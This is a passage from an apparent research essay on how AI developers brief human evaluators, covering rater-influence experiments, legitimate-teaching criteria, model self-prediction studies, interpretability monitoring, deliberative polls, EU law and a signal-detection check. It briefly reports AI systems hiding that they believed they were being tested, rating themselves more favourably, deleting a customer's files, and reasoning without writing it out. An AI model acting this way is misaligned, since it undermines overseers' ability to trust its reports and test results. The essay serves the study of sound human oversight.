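| The answer shown in its place | 21% |
| Nothing specific, such as "Good response. I like it" | 35.5% |

Only about a fifth of the explanations clearly adopted the substitute, and more than a third still described the original choice. Some people may have noticed the switch and decided it wasn't worth mentioning. Nine participants who never objected during the task described the switch in a questionnaire afterwards.

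The design also made the switch easy to miss. The page showed only one answer, without its label, so people couldn't compare it with the other. Many of the choices were probably close, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. Wu didn't ask people to choose again, so we can't tell from the experiment whether their preferences changed, though Wu cites earlier studies in which switched choices affected later ones. Because the switch came after the choice, an ordinary RLHF system would have recorded what people originally selected.

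Weak preferences can still matter a great deal in training. Wu also trained reward models with 30% of the labels reversed. This did little damage when the reversed labels came from clear cases, but it nearly destroyed the reward signal when they came from close ones. A briefing is also likely to influence close cases most. The usual accuracy check would probably be slow to reveal a problem, since reversing 10% of the labels at random lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in Wu's tests.

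Using AI judges wouldn't remove the influence. When an experimenter told language models that the other answer was much better and that they should reconsider, the typical model switched to it about 91% of the time.

So the objection is partly right. Developers shouldn't treat a person's first answer as their true opinion, or assume that a briefing spoils a view that was free of influence before. But that doesn't make every influence equally acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar argument with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle one of them to push a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. Similarly, a developer has to show two clips in some order, but it can choose the order at random instead of putting its favourite first.

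Even evaluators who form their preferences on the spot can have a better or worse basis for them, depending on whether the information they get is true, whether they know how the developer selected it, and whether they can question it. Someone who learns that an agent's report may not match its log, and then checks the log, has a better basis for a preference than someone who saw only one impressive report, even if neither had a preference beforehand. If anything, unstable preferences make restraint more important, because a small push from the developer can decide the result.

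### Developers' own rules on influence

Developers already publish rules about influence, but mainly for their models. The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 tells the model to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. It also rules out creating false impressions through selective emphasis or technically true statements. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, the constitution treats this as a sign that something has gone wrong, which is close to Breakey's sunlight test. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec told models not to steer users towards an agenda of their own, including by selective emphasis or by concealing relevant facts. OpenAI has since revised the document.

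Under either set of rules, the briefing that mentions only short tasks would be hard to justify if a model wrote it on its own initiative. Anthropic's rules also apply to Claude's dealings with Anthropic, so they would cover a Claude model that taught the company's evaluators. OpenAI's 2025 wording is less clear about a model that slants a lesson to serve its developer's agenda instead of its own. Both documents govern the conduct of models, so they don't bind an employee who picks the safe-driving video or writes the paragraph about the assistant's character. A company could close this gap by holding its own briefings to the standard it sets for its models.

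### Criteria for legitimate teaching

The cases support five requirements, none of which depends on settling the definition of manipulation:

- The overall impression is true, as well as each sentence. A prediction test can check this for beliefs about behaviour, and it would expose the briefing that left out long tasks.
- Evaluators know how the developer chose the material and what kinds of evidence are missing. This would allow a random sample of drives but not a video picked for its effect.
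- The lesson would still work if evaluators knew why each part was there. A warning about agents' reports passes easily, because knowing its purpose makes people more likely to check the log.
- Evaluators can contest the lesson. They can see the evidence behind it, ask for other cases and disagree without losing work.
- The teaching fits the evaluator's role, and the developer describes the resulting judgments accurately. Only in the role of extension should a developer teach its own values.

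This list leaves out intent because a careless briefing can mislead evaluators as badly as a deliberately deceptive one, and outsiders can rarely prove what a developer intended. A developer's incentive to win approval is a reason to look more closely at its briefing, but it doesn't make the briefing wrong, since almost every developer has that incentive, including those whose briefings are fair.

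The requirements can conflict. Evaluators can't absorb every fact that might matter, so a complete briefing may leave them understanding the system less well than a shorter one would. The developer then has to choose what to include, and can limit the damage by saying what it left out and making the full record available. Some useful checks also have to stay secret until the work is finished, because evaluators will take more care with an item if they know it tests whether they still hold a misconception. Courts handle a similar problem by telling jurors what kinds of evidence they won't hear. A developer can likewise tell evaluators beforehand that some items are checks, then show them which ones afterward.

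## Who should brief evaluators, and how to check the briefing

Evaluators can't easily tell whether a briefing meets these requirements. So it matters who writes it, and someone needs a way to check its effects without relying on the writer's good faith.

### Three possible authors

The developer could write the briefing, and so could the system or an outside body such as a university or a government testing institute.

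| Author | Knowledge of the system | Interest in the verdict | Speed of updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Has the test results, logs and incident reports | Usually wants approval | Fast, since it knows about each update in advance |
| System | Can explain single answers fairly well but predicts its own behaviour badly | Training may have rewarded it for approval | Immediate, but it may describe an earlier version of itself |
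| Outside body | Knows what it can test and what the developer discloses | Often less, unless it depends on the developer for money or access | Slow |

An outside body working alone would miss some faults that the developer found but never published, such as an agent once deleting a customer's files. It can also be biased. For example, an organisation that exists to warn people about AI may prefer a frightening briefing.

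It is probably best to split the work. The developer would hand over its records, and the outside body would decide what goes into the briefing. The developer could point out factual errors and publish objections, but it could not veto the briefing. The outside body could write the explanations, such as why an agent's report can differ from its log. The failure rates could go on a separate dated sheet, which the developer would replace after each update. The outside body would check a sample of the figures.

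### Can a system describe itself accurately?

The case for using the system as an author depends partly on whether it knows things about itself that others don't. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how often models did things such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objected, and then asked the models to predict these rates. They used nine sets of tests and 12 model versions, including some models both with and without extended reasoning.

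When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions were almost useless, with a correlation of 0.04 with their actual behaviour. The correlation rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. But when the researchers showed them the same questions and asked about "capable AI agents in general", their answers correlated slightly better with their own behaviour, at 0.28. The models seemed to be applying a general theory of AI assistants, though they rated themselves more favourably, predicting rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent.

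Blandfort and Pawar also gave a model's past results to Claude Sonnet 4, which predicted that model's behaviour better than the model itself did from the same results (0.28 compared with 0.19). This favours an outside author with access to the developer's records. Training a model on its own record sometimes improved its predictions, but it also changed the model's behaviour, so the predictions partly described how it behaved before the training.

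Models do better at explaining a decision they have just made. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and had them explain their answers. Other models then predicted what each one would say about a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure was the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

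gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For example, a rise in accuracy from 70% to 80% is a gain of one third, because it removes a third of the errors. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped slightly more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that models have some self-knowledge.

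But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men when swerving would have killed four women, and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

These results are compatible with Blandfort and Pawar's, because explaining one decision well enough to predict a very similar one is easier than forecasting how often something will happen. A system could therefore help explain the examples in a briefing, but the failure rates should come from tests.

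People may also get less from these explanations than models do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions before and after reading its explanation of an earlier answer. Accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth count this as an improvement in understanding, but it would be a bad result for evaluators, who would become much more confident and hardly any more accurate. Similarly, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that when people used an AI's answers in their own decisions, adding explanations raised their confidence but left accuracy at about 49%.

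In Hong and Roth's study, explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question. A persuasive detail could mislead people. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly took this as a sign of how GPT-4 would answer a question about police officers. The subject matters too. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* that explanations helped people predict a model's news summaries, but there was much more room for improvement with its medical suggestions.

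### Reading a system's internal activity

Researchers can also look inside a model instead of asking it about itself. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool from Anthropic that translates a model's internal activity into text:

1. The tool records the internal numbers that the model produces at some point in its work.
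2. A copy of the model turns these numbers into a written description.
3. Another copy tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone.
4. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, so the description has to carry information about them.

Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped reveal cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. A review panel would want to know this when weighing the model's test results.

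But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, and a fluent description could mislead a panel just as a model's own explanation can. The researchers checked their findings with other methods, and a briefing should report whether anyone has done this.

Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text may become more important as models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic already uses these tools in its monitoring, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For now, their output belongs in a briefing as provisional evidence, alongside the test results. Because this output comes from the developer, an outside body would need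 access to the model's internals to check it.

### A precedent from opinion polling

Organisers of deliberative polls already brief people before asking for their judgment. They want to know what the public would think about an issue after learning about it and discussing it. In November 2025, Meta, which sells AI glasses, and Stanford University held one on how such glasses should work. As the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) describes it, the process went like this:

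1. The organisers surveyed 319 people, chosen to represent the US population, and a separate control group.
2. An advisory committee vetted the briefing, which explained the technology and its limitations and gave arguments for and against each proposal.
3. Participants discussed the proposals in small groups and wrote questions for panels of competing experts.
4. The organisers surveyed both groups again. The control group had received no briefing and taken part in no discussions.

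Participants could also ask a chatbot about the briefing beforehand, and 56.5% did. The chatbot contained only the briefing materials and didn't answer questions about anything else. This shows that a developer can offer people a conversation and still decide its content in advance.

After the event, 47.2% of participants thought AI had a positive impact on their lives, up from 38.2%. This share rose in all ten national samples from Meta's forums between 2023 and 2025, by 1.1 to 11.8 percentage points. A control group can show whether an event caused such a rise, but not whether it did so by informing people or by winning them over.

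Other answers from the 2025 forum suggest that it wasn't simply a sales pitch. Opposition to glasses that decide when to record rose from 54.7% to 72.7%, and support for having no rules on public use fell from 35.8% to 24.3%. Some apparent gains in support may have come from people who previously had no opinion. Support for letting people decide how to use the glasses in public rose by 8.7 points, but "don't know" answers fell by 9 points and the average rating didn't change significantly.

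Outside vetting is probably the most useful part of the precedent. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that civil society groups and academics in the US and India checked the briefing for balance and accuracy for a similar forum on AI agents, which involved six companies. Some of the same people then answered participants' questions. This is convenient, but they could easily fail to mention in the discussion anything they had overlooked in the briefing. A developer would do better to have one group vet the briefing and another answer questions about it.

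Critics argue that balanced arguments aren't enough if the organisers choose what the arguments are about. In *Framing a Deliberation*, Barisione points out that organisers have the power to structure a deliberation, and looks for their framing in both the set-up and the information materials. For instance, a forum on who should control AI glasses may give less attention to whether companies should sell them at all. Barisione discusses competing frames as a possible remedy. Evaluators could read one text on whether an agent is useful enough to release and another on whether its worst failure is tolerable.

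Another critic, writing for openDemocracy about a European poll, says that organisers should test whether deliberation improves people's opinions. They could compare how well people perform relevant tasks with and without deliberation, and find out whether the briefing, the presentations or the discussions made the difference. Stanford has defended its neutrality partly by citing participants' very high ratings of the materials and experts. This is weak evidence, since people can also rate an AI highly while it is misleading them. The critic's proposal is better, and it is easier to run with evaluators than with voters, because some questions about an AI system have answers that anyone can check.

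### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act has two articles about what people should understand when they work with AI. Article 4 covers the staff of providers, who develop AI systems or put them on the market, and of deployers, who use them in their work. It originally required both to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy".

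The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened this duty from 27 July 2026. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Lawmakers wanted to reduce the burden on companies, especially small ones. The measures must still account for people's knowledge and the context in which they will use the system. The article also covers others who deal with a system's "operation and use" on the organisation's behalf. It is unclear whether that includes contractors who only rate outputs for training.

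Article 14 is more specific, but it applies only to high-risk systems, such as those that help select job applicants. Providers must supply such a system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a system's output), and override or stop the system.

*Digital Omnibus on AI* lists no changes to the wording of Article 14, but the 2026 regulation delayed the article's application. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses the Act lists, including hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The Commission can limit the requirement for some of these products if the other rules protect people equally well.

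Article 14 therefore makes the developer responsible for much of what overseers learn. It covers only people who oversee a system in use, so it would not cover a panel that decides whether to release one. Neither Article 14 nor Article 4 requires anyone to test whether people learned what they were taught, so a company could meet its duty under Article 4 with a training course that changes no one's judgment.

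### A procedure for briefing evaluators

The following procedure combines outside vetting, a control group, and a test of what people learned. No one has tried it as a whole.

1. **Diagnose.** The outside body gives some of the evaluators a prediction test and asks for their reasons. It looks for shared mistakes that would change a verdict.
2. **Write.** It drafts a text that corrects those mistakes, using the developer's records, and states what the text leaves out. Someone who disagrees with the draft then looks for slanted framing.
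3. **Choose an unbriefed group.** A random draw assigns some evaluators, perhaps a fifth, to read a text of the same length about the rating software. If people could choose their group, the more careful ones might all choose the briefing.
4. **Teach.** The other evaluators read the briefing, discuss it and ask questions.
5. **Test predictions.** Some days later, both groups predict the system's behaviour on new cases. If the briefed group does no better, the briefing has probably failed, however much people liked it.
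6. **Collect judgments.** Both groups judge the same outputs without knowing which group they are in. Some of the outputs are check items whose quality is already known.
7. **Compare the groups.** The outside body decides how to analyse the results before it sees them, so that no one can pick the version of the briefing that produced the most approvals.

A release panel of a dozen people is too small to divide like this. The developer could try the briefing on a larger group of similar people and then give the panel the version that passed. If evaluators are rating outputs for training, the developer can brief the unbriefed group after the comparison and then decide whether to use that group's earlier ratings.

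### Telling teaching from persuasion

A briefing may help evaluators tell good outputs from bad ones, or it may only persuade them to approve more of both. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, can separate these effects.

The theory supposes that each output gives the evaluator an impression of its quality. Good outputs make a better impression on average, but the two kinds overlap. The evaluator approves any output whose impression is above some threshold. Let H be the share of good outputs that evaluators approve, and F the share of bad ones. Then

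d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)].

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average impressions of good and bad outputs, and it is 0 if evaluators can't tell the two apart. The threshold, c, is 0 when it lies halfway between those averages and negative when it is lower, which means evaluators approve more readily.

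The figures below are invented to illustrate the check:

| Group | Good outputs approved (H) | Bad outputs approved (F) | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbriefed | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| After real teaching | 80% | 25% | 1.52 | −0.08 |
| After persuasion | 85% | 60% | 0.78 | −0.64 |

For the unbriefed group, z(0.70) is 0.524 and z(0.40) is −0.253, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of 0.777. Teaching nearly doubles sensitivity and hardly changes the threshold for approval. Persuasion doesn't change sensitivity but makes people much more willing to approve. Because the persuaded group approves more of the good outputs than the taught group does, a developer who reported only that approval rate could present the persuasive briefing as the better one.

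The check needs a fair number of judgments. With 100 good and 100 bad outputs per group, the difference of 0.74 between the taught and unbriefed groups would have a margin of error of about 0.5. With 20 of each, the margin would be about 1.2, which is larger than the difference itself, so the developer would learn very little from the result. These margins assume independent judgments, so the real uncertainty will be larger if a few people supply most of them.

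A briefing can lower evaluators' threshold for approval without manipulating them. Evaluators who wrongly believed that most of a system's work was bad may have good reason to approve more of it once they learn the true failure rate. A briefing might also both improve sensitivity and push people towards approval. The developer should therefore report both sensitivity and the threshold, and identify the fact in the briefing that justifies any large change in the threshold.

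### When no one knows the true quality

Without check items, a developer sees only the overall approval rate, which can't show whether a briefing taught evaluators or just persuaded them to approve more. Suppose that 80% of a system's outputs are good, but no one knows this. At the rates in the table, the unbriefed group would approve 64% of all outputs and the taught group 69%. But a mildly persuasive briefing that led people to approve 75% of good outputs and 46% of bad ones would also produce about 69% approval, with no improvement in sensitivity.

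Check items only partly solve this problem, because someone has to decide which outputs are good. If the developer decides and shares the evaluators' misconception, both will be wrong about the same items and the briefing will seem to work. Whoever decides could instead use evidence that evaluators don't see, such as a log that shows whether an agent did what it reported, or could plant faults in sound work. But people can only plant faults they have already thought of, and evaluators who learn to find those may do no better with unfamiliar ones.

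The items may also be easier than ordinary work, since quality is easiest to establish for short tasks with clear answers. A briefing could then score well on the check but help little with a long research report. For such work, a developer can keep the evaluators' verdicts and calculate d′ months later, when users have found which outputs were wrong. That is too late for the original release decision, and some faults will still have gone unnoticed, but it would show whether to use the same briefing for the next version.
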